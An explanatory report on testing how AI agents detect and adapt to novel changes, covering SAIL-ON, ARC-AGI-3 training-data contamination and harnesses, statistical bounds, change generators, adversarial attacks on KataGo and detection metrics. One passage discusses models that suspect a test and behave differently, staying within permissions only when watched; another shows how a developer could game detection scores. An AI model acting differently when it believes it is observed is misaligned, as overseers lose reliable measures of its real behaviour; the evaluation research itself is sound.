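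By the end of the program, each agent also had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains and in a fourth with military relevance. This makes it less useful for a team to guess the changes in advance. A team might foresee many of the changes someone would make to Monopoly, but routines written for altered rents do not help an agent balance a pole. Several domains also mean several authors, who are unlikely to have all the same blind spots.

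The firewall seems like the right answer to the question "anticipated by whom?" It ensures that the test measures developer-aware generalization to the individual changes, and without some such barrier a good result is hard to interpret. But the barrier did not cover the types of change. In its call, DARPA asked agent teams and evaluation teams to update the novelty hierarchy together, and in the final phase the agents had to classify each novelty in a language that both sides had agreed on, so the developers could build the list of types into their agents. DARPA also asked agent teams to give feedback on the generators after using them in evaluations. The program held three major evaluations, so a careful team could learn something about an evaluator's habits from one to the next.

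Holder and colleagues consider the firewall essential, but they report that hiding the novelties makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify results. A reviewer has to see the changes to tell whether an agent recovered because it was adaptable or because the changes were mild. Once the changes are published, future developers can see them too.

The ARC Prize Foundation has tried to reduce this conflict by dividing the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 into three groups. It has made 25 public. It uses another 55 to test commercial models over the internet, which creates a small risk of a leak. It guards the remaining 55 closely and uses them for its competition. Outsiders can examine the format and play the public games. But the foundation deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practicing on the public games would help little. As a result,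 reviewers also learn little about the private games from the public ones. Evaluators could recover some openness by publishing each hidden change when they retire it, but they would then have to invent replacements.

### How secrecy fails with language models

SAIL-ON's firewall separated groups of people, but information about a test can also reach a large language model through its training data. That data may include discussions of the test, public examples of it, or large numbers of practice tasks that resemble it. The developers may not know what the model has learned from it.

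*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that a model may have been familiar with the first two versions of ARC, a test made up of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver applies the same transformation to a new grid. Models receive the grids as rows of digits, with each digit representing a color. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions did not mention ARC or explain which digit meant which color. The model's written reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. The most plausible explanation is that the model had seen a good deal of ARC material in training and recognized the puzzles by their format.

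The test puzzles were private, so the model had probably not memorized the answers. But Chollet and colleagues argue that if the public and private puzzles are very similar, a model that has practiced enough on the public kind will do well on the private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could cause this. A model writes new puzzles of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the successful reasoning. Enough repetitions produce millions of puzzles that densely cover the space of possible puzzles. Chollet and colleagues believe that some overfitting of this kind has occurred, but they cannot tell whether anybody intended it or measure how much it raises scores.

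Knowledge of a test can also enter through the harness, the software around a model that determines what it receives at each step and what it can store. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three of its public games, then tried them on public games the researchers had not seen. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one, but in another it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that such scores partly measure the intelligence of the people who designed the harness. It decided that its official ranking would test models without special preparation for ARC-AGI-3, and it uses Chollet's term for the aim, developer-aware generalization.

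Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose quickly. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model on the official ranking scored 0.5%. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the 55 games reserved for commercial models, using a standard harness that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The same model reached 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter from its provider, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

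These results are strong evidence that current models can work out the rules and goals of small games they have not played before. It is harder to establish how much of the improvement reflects developer-aware generalization. The individual games were hidden, but the type of test had been public since March, and we can't tell from the scores how much developers had prepared for games of that type. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% also shows that the test measures the model together with its harness, so a fair judgment of what the developers anticipated has to include the people who built the harness.

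Secrecy can also fail during the test, if the model recognizes a planted oddity as a test. In the earlier example, the copy command on a computer deletes files. If the computer otherwise holds only three tidy folders and shows no sign that anyone has worked on it, a model may infer that someone arranged the situation to see what it will do, even if it had not anticipated that particular change. The Gemini 3 transcript makes this more credible, since that model apparently identified a type of test from its format alone. However, recognizing a familiar puzzle format is easier than recognizing a single unfamiliar oddity as staged.

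A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better or worse than it would at work. It may look for the catch and so detect changes it would otherwise miss. It may also stay within its permissions because it expects someone to check, or take risks because it believes nothing real can break. This distortion is most troubling when measuring safe failure, because people want to know how the agent behaves when it believes the situation is real.

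An evaluator can check whether the test itself affects the agent's behavior. One control is to run the agent in the same surroundings without any change and count how often it reports one anyway. Another is to make the same change in more and less realistic settings. If the agent's behavior varies with realism, some of what the evaluator measured was a response to being tested.

### What sixty trials without a failure support

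Suppose all these precautions have worked. An evaluator draws 60 changes independently from a generator and confronts the agent with each of them once, and the agent never fails. If the agent's true failure rate on such changes is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)⁶⁰. For p = 5% that chance is 4.6%, and for p = 10% it is about 0.2%. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a chance of exactly 5%:

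p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

If an agent goes through about 60 trials without a failure, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 5% of changes of the kind tested. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The trials have to be independent, which rules out the common shortcut of repeating a few changes many times. If the evaluator draws only 6 changes and runs each one ten times, an agent that copes with a change once may well cope with it every time. In the worst case the repetitions add nothing, and the bound is 39%, as it would be for 6 trials rather than 60. The bound also covers only what the evaluator counted as a failure. For example, 60 completed tasks don't bound how often the agent exceeded its permissions along the way.

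Most importantly, the figure applies only to changes drawn the way the generator draws them. If no change is more than twice as common in real use as in the generator's output, the failure rate in real use is at most twice as high, so the bound becomes about 10%. If some changes may be ten times as common, the bound rises to 49%, which is too high to be much use. The test gives no bound for changes that the generator cannot produce.

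This calculation holds whether or not the changes surprise anybody. It would hold even if the developers had trained their agent on the generator for a year, as long as they had not seen the 60 test changes. Keeping the generator secret matters for a different inference, that an agent which coped with these changes would also cope with other kinds. That inference is much stronger if the developers had no chance to prepare for the whole range of changes the generator can produce. But no formula supports it, and its strength depends on a judgment about how different the test changes were from anything the agent had been prepared for.

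### Estimating the chance of an unseen type

Although nobody can list the changes that everyone has overlooked, it is possible to estimate how often such changes will turn up. Suppose an organization has collected 200 reports of unexpected events that its agents met at work and has sorted them into types. Some types occur many times, and 30 types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a type not yet on the list is the number of types seen once divided by the number of reports:

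30 / 200 = 15%.

This is reasonable because any of the 200 reports could have been the last to arrive. If the last report belonged to one of the 30 types seen once, the other 199 would contain nothing like it, and it would have been a new type. This is true of 30 of the 200 reports, so the chance that the next report will be a new type is about 30 in 200. Alan Turing devised the method while working on the Enigma codes during the Second World War, and ecologists use it to estimate how much of a forest's life their samples have missed.

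*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates how likely a fuzzer is to discover something new. A fuzzer tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Someone whose fuzzer finds no crash in a week is in the same position as an evaluator whose agent has never failed. Böhme treats each input as an animal caught in a forest and each path it takes through the program's code as a species. Dividing the number of paths seen exactly once by the number of inputs gives the estimated chance that the next input will take a new path. In one example, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs on a widely used image library after twelve hours, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimate was about 7 in a million. After a full day, with 124.8 million inputs and 95 such paths, it was about 8 in ten million. No input had caused a crash, so any input that did would have to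 take a new path. The estimate is therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a detectable error. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states this conclusion in general form.

Böhme tested several such estimates on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and found them fairly accurate, and more accurate as the number of inputs grew. With 200 reports the estimates are much less precise. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is below 1/n for n samples, so its typical error with 200 reports is up to 7 percentage points. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes to check how reliable related estimates are for predicting how much of a program a fuzzer can ever reach.

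The method depends on several assumptions, and reports about agents satisfy them less well than fuzzing does.

- **The sample must come from the world one wants to know about.** Böhme stresses that the estimate holds only within the fuzzer's search space, and compares this to a net that catches no species smaller than its mesh. Most fuzzers never alter the operating system or the date, so errors that depend on those stay out of reach. Incident reports likewise omit events that nobody noticed.
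- **The probabilities must stay roughly stable.** Many fuzzers concentrate on whatever has recently produced something new, which shifts the probabilities. In Böhme's example a related forecast of how much code the fuzzer would cover went wrong for this reason. After ten minutes it predicted a rise from 70.5% to 71.7% within five minutes, and the actual figure was 83.3%. An organization that gives its agents new tools or new kinds of work changes the probabilities in a similar way.
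- **Somebody must be able to sort events into types.** A fuzzer identifies paths automatically. With incident reports, the answer depends on how finely people sort. If every report counts as its own type, the estimate is 200/200, or 100%. If people use only the two headings "hardware" and "software", and each has several reports, it is 0%.

The estimate also covers only how often new types occur, not how harmful they are. Boult and colleagues observe that nobody can know the risk of an unknown item until it becomes known. If there is a 15% chance of something new, it could be harmless or catastrophic.

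One can combine this estimate with the bound from the 60 trials. Suppose, favorably, that the generator covers every type on the organization's list in the proportions in which they occur and, cautiously, that the agent fails on every change whose type is not on the list. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 15% + 85% × 4.9%, or about 19%. Most of that comes from types the generator does not contain, so even if the agent passed another 3,000 trials with the same generator, the figure would only fall to about 15%.

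## How changes are produced for tests

In its call for SAIL-ON, DARPA required each evaluation team to choose a domain in which a capable AI program already existed, so that the program's normal performance could serve as a baseline. The team's novelty generator had to produce changes of every type in the novelty hierarchy, at increasing levels of difficulty, and the team had to identify the type of each change. Most importantly, neither the agents nor their developers should find the changes easy to predict, so DARPA preferred unpredictable generators to prepared lists.

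These requirements conflict to some extent. Authors need control over a change to set its type and difficulty, but the changes they control closely tend to be ones that other people could also have thought of. Methods for producing changes differ mainly in how much of each change the author specifies and how much is left to software.

### Changes written by hand

The simplest method is to write each change as a small piece of code with a few adjustable numbers. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) does this for MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds in which an agent moves from square to square, picks up keys, opens doors and tries to reach a goal. NovGrid comes with eleven ready-made changes. One changes which key opens a door, another makes a door require two keys, and a third makes it safe to walk on lava, which normally ends the attempt with no reward. Others change the agent's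 actions, for example by letting it pick up objects from two squares away.

Balloch and colleagues sort the changes by their effect on the length of the best solution. A barrier lengthens it, as when a door starts to require a second key. A shortcut shortens it, as when lava becomes harmless. A delta leaves the length the same, as when a blue key replaces a yellow one.

MiniGrid builds a new grid at the start of every attempt. NovGrid counts the attempts and, when the count reaches a number the experimenter has chosen, replaces the function that builds the grid with one that builds the changed version. The agent is not told. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that the agent also cannot see the changes directly. For example, the keys look the same, and the agent has to try the yellow one to learn that it no longer works.

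A small change to the environment can undo a lot of training. Balloch and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent for 500,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with two keys and one door, then switched which key opened the door. The agent's performance fell sharply and took about 300,000 more steps to level off, at a lower reward than before.

NovGrid keeps the list of actions, the format of the observations and the agent's goal constant. This makes it easy to plug in almost any learning agent, but means that no NovGrid test can include a new kind of sensor reading or a new instruction.

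*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a richer grid world, modeled on the game Minecraft. The agent has to build a pogo stick. It breaks trees into logs, turns logs into planks, combines materials at a crafting table according to recipes, and trades with other characters while a rival competes for the same resources. Researchers can change the layout, the objects and characters, the recipes, or the available actions and their effects and costs. A single line in a configuration file can set, for example, whether the agent can break an object by hand, only with a tool, or not at all.

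Authors can also combine NovelGym's changes. Ten changes that don't conflict with one another yield 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different altered worlds, and their author is unlikely to have thought through most of them. The effect of a change still depends on the agent. Flipping the layout of the rooms disrupts an agent that has memorized a route, but perhaps not one that steers by its distance sensors.

### Altering Monopoly

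Kejriwal and Thomas's Monopoly generator supports hundreds of changes, which an experimenter can combine. They demonstrated a small selection at a machine-learning conference in 2020, and some had effects that are easy to overlook. One change raised the number of dice from two to three, four or five. A player on Park Place normally has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk, two squares ahead, on the next roll. With three or more dice, the lowest total is at least 3, so the chance is zero. Owning neighboring properties therefore brings in less rent, but owning all four railroads, which are spread around the board, remains profitable. Another change stretched each tax square to five squares in a row, so a player could pay the tax several times in one trip around the board.

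Test developers can also specify a range of values for a change and let the software choose. For example, the software can draw a new number of dice before each game, so that the agent has to adapt to the range of possibilities. Changes can also be hard to detect. An agent would notice a third die immediately, but it would need to see many rolls to tell that a die is biased.

For the SAIL-ON evaluations, Kejriwal and Thomas used a library of about 45 to 50 changes and kept the generator secret. A library of this size resembles the prepared list that DARPA hoped to avoid, and its changes were unpredictable mostly because the generator was secret. Angry Birds testbeds in the same program also used changes that people had programmed into the game.

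Monopoly also shows how a generator can accidentally reveal a change. An agent receives the state of the game as data, so a new color might appear as an unfamiliar word that crashes the agent or immediately reveals the change. Kejriwal and Thomas designed the simulator to make such crashes less likely and tested each team's agent before the formal evaluation. They trusted teams not to build agents that looked for clues in the data format.

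### Languages for describing any change

A change written for one environment, such as Monopoly, usually can't be applied to another, such as CartPole. Molineaux and colleagues wanted a generator of changes that could work in any environment, and their notation of elementary edits makes this possible. Someone first describes the environment in the notation, listing its objects, actions, events and gradual processes, and the rules for producing starting situations. Software can then apply edits at random, regardless of what the environment represents. Of the thirty edits to the way a world works, ten alter which states can exist, six alter what agents can do, eight alter sudden events and six alter gradual processes.

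Molineaux and colleagues cite an early example of software that invents rules, a 1992 system called Metagame. It generated chess-like games, and its rules and constraints were specific to such games. Their own language has no built-in board, and its edits can be combined in sequences of any length, so there are infinitely many possible changes.

A supply this large includes many useless changes. A random edit may give every property in Monopoly a temperature that no rule refers to, or remove the only event that can end the game. Each edit also changes only a description of the environment. When Molineaux and colleagues published the language in 2023, no simulator could run its descriptions directly, so someone had to program each chosen change into the real game.

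### One change, from description to altered game

*Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer, 2023) describes a process in which software proposes changes and a developer selects, programs and tests them. One of the paper's Monopoly changes, developed in six steps, raised the amount that players collect for passing the GO square from $200 to $1,000.

1. **Describe the game.** The developer writes a model of Monopoly in the transformation language. In this model, passing GO has the effect of increasing a player's cash by 200.
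2. **Run the generator.** The developer chooses a type of novelty, and the software produces at least 100 files, each containing a changed version of the model. This takes about five minutes. For the GO change, the software has to replace one effect with another in which the amount is 1,000, a number that the generator chose.
3. **Choose a candidate.** The developer reads through the files and picks a change that looks promising, sometimes combining parts of several files. This takes about half an hour.
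4. **Program the change.** The Monopoly simulator has a function that pays players for passing GO. The developer writes a replacement that takes the same inputs, so the rest of the program can call it as before. The first change of a given type takes about an hour to program, and later ones about 20 minutes.
5. **Test it.** A baseline agent plays three tournaments of 10,000 games each under the new rule. It normally wins about 69% of its games against three copies of a simpler program. With the $1,000 payment it won about 20% fewer games than usual, or roughly 55%.
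6. **Revise or discard it.** If the agent's results had barely moved, the developer could have tried another amount, such as $500, or dropped the change.

Every player receives the extra cash, but it hurts a strong player, probably because Monopoly players win by bankrupting the others with high rents. Kejriwal and Thomas note that the usual $200 is too little to keep a player without income in the game for long. With $1,000 per round, weaker players survive longer and have more chances to get lucky.

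The process takes two to four hours per change, not counting the initial model of the game. Of the twelve Monopoly changes that Bercasio and colleagues tested, eleven altered the baseline agent's number of wins by more than 9%. The exception, a rule that players lose $500 at GO, increased the agent's wins by 4 to 5%.

The initial model can introduce errors. In the original game, a player who rolls doubles gets an extra turn. The developers included this rule in their model, but the simulator they were using did not have it. The generator then proposed changes to the extra-turn rule that departed too far from the game the agents were playing.

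Bercasio and colleagues argue that their method reduces human bias because software produces the ideas and people only evaluate them. This seems partly right. A developer who would have thought only of new objects may now see a changed event and recognize its value. But the developer still discards most of the 100 files on a hunch, and Bercasio and colleagues expect developers to learn which kinds of edit usually work. After a few dozen changes, those preferences may make the selection almost as predictable as a list developers wrote themselves.

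### Searching for an agent's weaknesses

An evaluator can search directly for situations in which a particular agent fails, rather than altering the environment and hoping that the change matters. The evaluator needs to specify very little about what the search will find. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* to test KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, without changing the rules of the game.

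Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to play Go against a fixed copy of the program KataGo, whereas strong Go programs learn mostly by playing against themselves. The adversary started from random play and learned only from its own moves, so it did not come to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. At first it would have lost every game against the full program, so it started against early, weak versions and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

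The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, after using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. It induced KataGo to pass, so the game ended while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then blocked KataGo from passing too early and repeated the search. The second adversary found the cyclic attack, in which KataGo forms a large ring of stones and fails to detect that the adversary is about to capture the ring.

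Go programmers measure look-ahead in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. The second adversary beat the modified KataGo in 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, a level at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The same adversary also won 72% of games against the original program at ten million visits. Yet both adversaries lose to human amateurs. Human experts have learned the cyclic attack and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

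In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions that showed the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this training completely stopped the original adversary, but that new adversaries could still win. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, a new version of the cyclic attack beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Another adversary used what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. In February 2024 the developer added both attacks to the training. A further cyclic variant still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

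Tseng and colleagues also tried a defense that alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. A newly trained adversary then beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computing. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that this adversary's win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits. But the protection was partial, since the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. *Vision transformer*, another page from the project, reports that replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a different one did not remove the weakness either.

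The weakness may persist. In August 2026 the Go champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat top programs by deliberately playing foolishly, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him but does not establish which versions are still vulnerable.

Unlike the other methods, adversarial search can find changes that nobody specified in advance. Nobody had written down the cyclic attack or any recipe for it, and it surprised both the people who ran the search and the people who built the programs. Adversarial search also has three drawbacks.

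- **It is narrow.** Most of the reliable attacks that Tseng and colleagues found were variants of the cyclic one. A search rewarded only for winning has no reason to look elsewhere once it finds a weakness, whereas DARPA wanted changes across the whole hierarchy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method called MADRID that addresses this problem with a quality-diversity search, which collects many different failures instead of the single worst one. It also needs no trained opponent.
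- **It requires access to the agent.** Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position they liked. An evaluator who can only observe an agent at work cannot do this.
- **It does not measure how often an agent fails.** The adversary's 95.7% is the share of games that KataGo loses to an opponent trained to beat it. It gives no estimate of how often an ordinary opponent would stumble on the same pattern.

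AGNI, a pipeline for testing language-model agents, also starts from the agent, but it derives its changes from the agent's own successful runs.

### Changes that must matter

Every method produces some changes that are useless as tests, so evaluators filter them out. Bercasio and colleagues say a change should affect the agent's performance, change what it observes, and alter how well different strategies work. For most tests, this means a change has to matter to the task, leave the task solvable, and be hard to avoid. These conditions are sensible, but each removes some of the surprises that an open-world test is supposed to contain.

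One of two common ways to check whether a change matters is to examine the description of the environment, as Molineaux and colleagues do in their formal test for object novelties. Their test correctly rules out the temperature of Monopoly properties as irrelevant. But this kind of check covers only what the description includes. If an underwater simulation leaves out corrosion, a change in water chemistry will look irrelevant, although it could destroy a real vehicle.

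The second way is to run a baseline agent and see whether its results change, as Bercasio and colleagues did. With the rules unchanged, their agent won an average of 6,943 games per set of 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 46 between sets. If a change turned one win in 500 into a catastrophic loss, the agent would win about 14 fewer games per set. That drop is far too small to stand out from the normal variation, so the filter would probably discard the change as harmless, even though rare disasters of this kind are among the main reasons to test agents.

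A baseline agent can also miss changes that would help it. If lava becomes harmless, an agent that has learned to avoid lava will keep walking around it and score the same as before. The filter then rejects the change, although it would be a good test of whether a more curious agent notices an opportunity. An evaluator who uses both checks would catch this case, because the rules of the grid world refer to lava.

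If a test keeps only the changes that make a baseline agent fail, the failure rate measured on them is a poor guide to the failure rate on changes in general. The test may also favor a new agent over the baseline, because the changes were not selected to make the new agent fail.

### Changes that must leave the task solvable

A failed trial shows little about an agent if nobody could have succeeded. Some changes to Monopoly have this problem. In one demonstration by Kejriwal and Thomas, every property except Boardwalk and Park Place turned green. If different players bought those two, neither would sell, so nobody could charge high enough rents to bankrupt the others. Since all players kept collecting $200 per round, the game could go on forever.

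A low score from a baseline agent does not prove that a task is impossible. Bercasio and colleagues also tested changes in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, where their baseline agent normally won 99.1% of its games. One change rotated the agent an extra 15 degrees to the left each time it turned, and the agent won none of its 1,000 games. Its normal turns were 45 degrees, so left turns became 60 degrees and right turns became 30. An agent that worked this out could still have faced in twelve directions.

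An evaluator needs at least one success, by a person, a retrained agent or planning software, to show that a task is solvable. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a system that trains agents in increasingly varied environments and applies a related check. The system creates new environments by randomly changing existing ones, but it only uses an existing environment this way if that environment's agent has earned enough reward there. It then adds a limited number of the new environments, giving priority to those least like the ones it already has.

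This filter can remove the best opportunities to test improvisation, because it discards changes whose solutions the evaluator's software cannot find. Suppose that in NovelGym the agent can no longer break trees by hand and needs an axe. The recipe for an axe requires a stick and planks, which come from trees, so planning software that has only the recipes would find no solution, and the filter would discard the change. But if one of the traders has an axe, the agent could buy it.

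The filter also removes nearly every test of safe failure, because the remaining tasks all have solutions and the agent should never abandon them. Evaluators could instead keep the impossible changes as a separate set and score how the agent gives up. They would have to mix both sets in the same series of trials, since an agent that knew which kind it was facing would not have to decide whether to give up.

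### Changes that must be hard to avoid

Even a relevant, solvable change tests nothing if the agent never encounters it. Suppose a grid has two doors, and one of them now requires a different key. An agent that always uses the other door will succeed without noticing the change. The evaluator can remove the unchanged door so that every agent has to deal with the changed lock.

Each way around the change that the evaluator closes is also a possible solution. If the test has one door and two keys, the agent can succeed only by trying the other key. The evaluator planned that solution, so finding it is weaker evidence of improvisation than finding one that nobody planned. Removing a second door can also hide good judgment. An agent might sensibly take that door because the first lock behaved strangely, or take it out of habit and succeed by luck. Leaving the second door in place and recording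 whether the agent tried the first one would distinguish these cases.

The requirement that a change alter the agent's observations excludes a different group, imperceptible novelties, such as chemical damage to a part of an underwater vehicle's hull that has no sensor. Leaving out such cases is fair when comparing agents. But an operator deciding whether to send the vehicle out needs to know how much harm hidden damage could do and whether routine precautions, such as a depth limit, would contain it.

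## How detection and adaptation are scored

An evaluator needs a way to tell whether an agent noticed a change and recovered from it. The SAIL-ON program used the same procedure across its games. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022) describes this procedure and proposes measures that the program later used, some in revised form.

### The standard trial

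A trial is one run through a series of instances. An instance is a single task, such as one game of Monopoly or one level of Angry Birds, in which the player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs sheltered by blocks. The procedure has five steps.

1. Before the trial, the agent trains on unchanged instances only.
2. The trial begins with more unchanged instances. The agent gets one attempt at each, in a fixed order, and does not know how many there will be.
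3. At a point hidden from the agent, the evaluator switches to the changed environment. Every later instance contains the same change, until the trial ends.
4. For each instance, the evaluator records the agent's score and the probability the agent assigns to a change having occurred. The agent also supplies a threshold, and any probability above it counts as a report of a change.
5. The evaluator resets the agent to its original state, which erases whatever it learned, and begins the next trial.

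A baseline agent, a strong program with no components for handling novelty, plays the same sequence. In their demonstration, Pinto and colleagues made 18 changes to Angry Birds and ran 50 trials for each. Each trial had 10 to 20 unchanged levels followed by 100 changed ones, so each of the two agents they tested, A and B, played about 100,000 levels.

The reset ensures that every trial tests the same agent, but it also prevents the procedure from measuring whether an agent gets better at handling changes by experiencing them. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues want an open-world learner to improve in this way.

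Langley calls a plot of the agent's score over time a novelty response curve. Langley had in mind long runs with several changes, where the score drops after each change and climbs again as the agent recovers, giving the curve a scalloped shape. Langley recommends averaging over tens of runs for reliable results. But if the changes come at random times to keep the agent from anticipating them, the drops occur at different points in different runs. Stretching or shrinking the runs to line up the drops would obscure how quickly the agent recovers. Langley therefore suggests measuring the time to detection separately from the rate of improvement after detection. The problem is smaller in a trial with only one change, because evaluators can count instances from the change.

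Even a well-aligned average can make a sudden recovery look gradual. Suppose an agent recovers all at once, when it finds the right explanation, and is equally likely to do so at any of the 100 changed instances. Its average score over many trials rises in a straight line, as if it had learned a little from every instance.

### Why a high accuracy can hide false alarms

Pinto and colleagues show that the usual measures for classification problems work badly for detection, even though the agent labels each instance as changed or unchanged, as in an ordinary classification problem. These measures are accuracy (the share of all labels that are right), precision (the share of the agent's reports of a change that are right) and recall (the share of changed instances that the agent reports). The table gives Pinto and colleagues' results for both agents on change 15.

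| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Trials with a false alarm before the change | 16% | 0% |

Agent A raised a false alarm in 8 of its 50 trials and Agent B in none, although the agents look equally good in the first three rows. The false alarms hardly affect accuracy because a trial contains so few unchanged instances. If an agent reports a change one instance too early, only one label in more than a hundred is wrong.

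Accuracy can be very misleading when a trial has many more changed than unchanged instances. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a trial has 10 unchanged and 100 changed instances, and a program reports a change on every instance. Its accuracy is 91% and its recall is 100%, although its reports carry no information. A program that never reports a change has an accuracy of 9%. Balanced accuracy, which weights unchanged and changed instances equally, is 50% for both programs, even though neither has detected anything.

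Accuracy can also score an agent that detects a change lower than one that never does. Agent A never detected change 1 or change 16, and its accuracy on them was 0.16 and 0.19. On change 8, Agent B's accuracy was only 0.14, but it correctly detected the change in 54% of trials and raised no false alarms. It needed about 53 changed instances to do so, and each of those counted as an error. Precision is undefined for a trial in which the agent reports nothing. On change 13, Agent B was right in 48 of 50 trials, but one trial without a report left its average precision undefined.

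### Counting trials instead of instances

Pinto and colleagues propose to judge each trial as a whole, with three measures.

- **Correctly detected trials** are those in which the agent reports a change at least once after the switch and never before it. The measure is their share of all trials.
- **Wrongly detected trials** are those with at least one report before the switch, again as a share of all trials.
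- **Instances needed to detect** is the number of changed instances that pass before the agent's first report, averaged over the correctly detected trials only.

An agent gets no credit for a trial if it reports a change even once before the change happens, no matter how early. Pinto and colleagues defend this rule on the grounds that an agent that reports too soon cannot know how many unchanged instances remain, so it deserves no credit for being only one instance early.

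On change 15, Agent A correctly detected the change in 84% of trials and needed 8.8 instances to do so, while Agent B detected it in every trial and needed 8.3. Papers differ in how they count this delay. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a set of Angry Birds tests, includes the instance on which the agent reports the change, so an agent that reports it on the first changed instance scores 1 there but 0 under the definition above.

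None of these measures is enough by itself. The delay leaves out every trial the agent missed, so an agent that detects a change only when it is obvious can look fast. The share of correctly detected trials, for its part, can be well above zero for a program that detects nothing. Suppose a program ignores the game and reports a change at random, with a chance of 1% at each instance. In a trial with 15 unchanged and 100 changed instances, it has a 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 86.0% chance of staying silent before the switch and a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63.4% chance of reporting at least once afterwards. Its share of correctly detected trials is therefore

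0.860 × 0.634 ≈ 54.5%,

almost the same as Agent B's 54% on change 8. Only the false alarms reveal the difference. The random program would raise one in 14% of trials, whereas Agent B raised none in 50.

Detection scores are comparable only between trials with similar numbers of unchanged instances, because each additional unchanged instance gives an agent another chance to raise a false alarm. With 40 unchanged instances instead of 15, the random program would spoil 33% of its trials with false alarms. Pinto and colleagues describe their detection measures as independent of the number of unchanged instances, but this is true only in the sense that the formulas don't contain that number.

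The agents also know that every trial contains exactly one change, which a developer could exploit. If the developer knew that the switch always comes after 10 to 20 instances, the agent could count instances and report a change at instance 21 every time. It would correctly detect the change in 100% of trials with an average delay of 5 instances, a better result than Agent B's on change 15. Evaluators can prevent this by varying the switch point widely and including some trials with no change.

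Gamage and colleagues distinguish two versions of the test. In the uninformed version, the agent has to find the change itself. In the informed version, the evaluator announces the change and scores only adaptation. Comparing the same agent's recovery in both versions would show how much failing to notice the change had hurt its performance. They did not make this comparison, since they ran their learning agents only in the informed version and the others only in the uninformed one.

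### Formulas for recovery, with an example

Measures of recovery start from the agent's ordinary score on the task, such as points or the share of games won. Suppose higher scores are better and a trial has 100 changed instances.

- The baseline agent averages 80 before the change and 10 in its last ten instances.
- The tested agent averages 30 over all instances after the change, 20 in the first ten of them and 40 in the last ten.

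| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty reaction performance, 2022 version | tested agent after ÷ (baseline before + tested agent after) | 30 ÷ (80 + 30) ≈ 0.27 |
| Novelty reaction performance, 2025 version | tested agent after ÷ baseline before | 30 ÷ 80 = 0.375 |
| Comparison with the baseline after the change | tested agent at the end ÷ (baseline at the end + tested agent at the end) | 40 ÷ (10 + 40) = 0.80 |
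| Improvement over time | tested agent at the end ÷ (tested agent at the start + tested agent at the end) | 40 ÷ (20 + 40) ≈ 0.67 |

In the last two rows, "start" and "end" mean the first and last ten changed instances.

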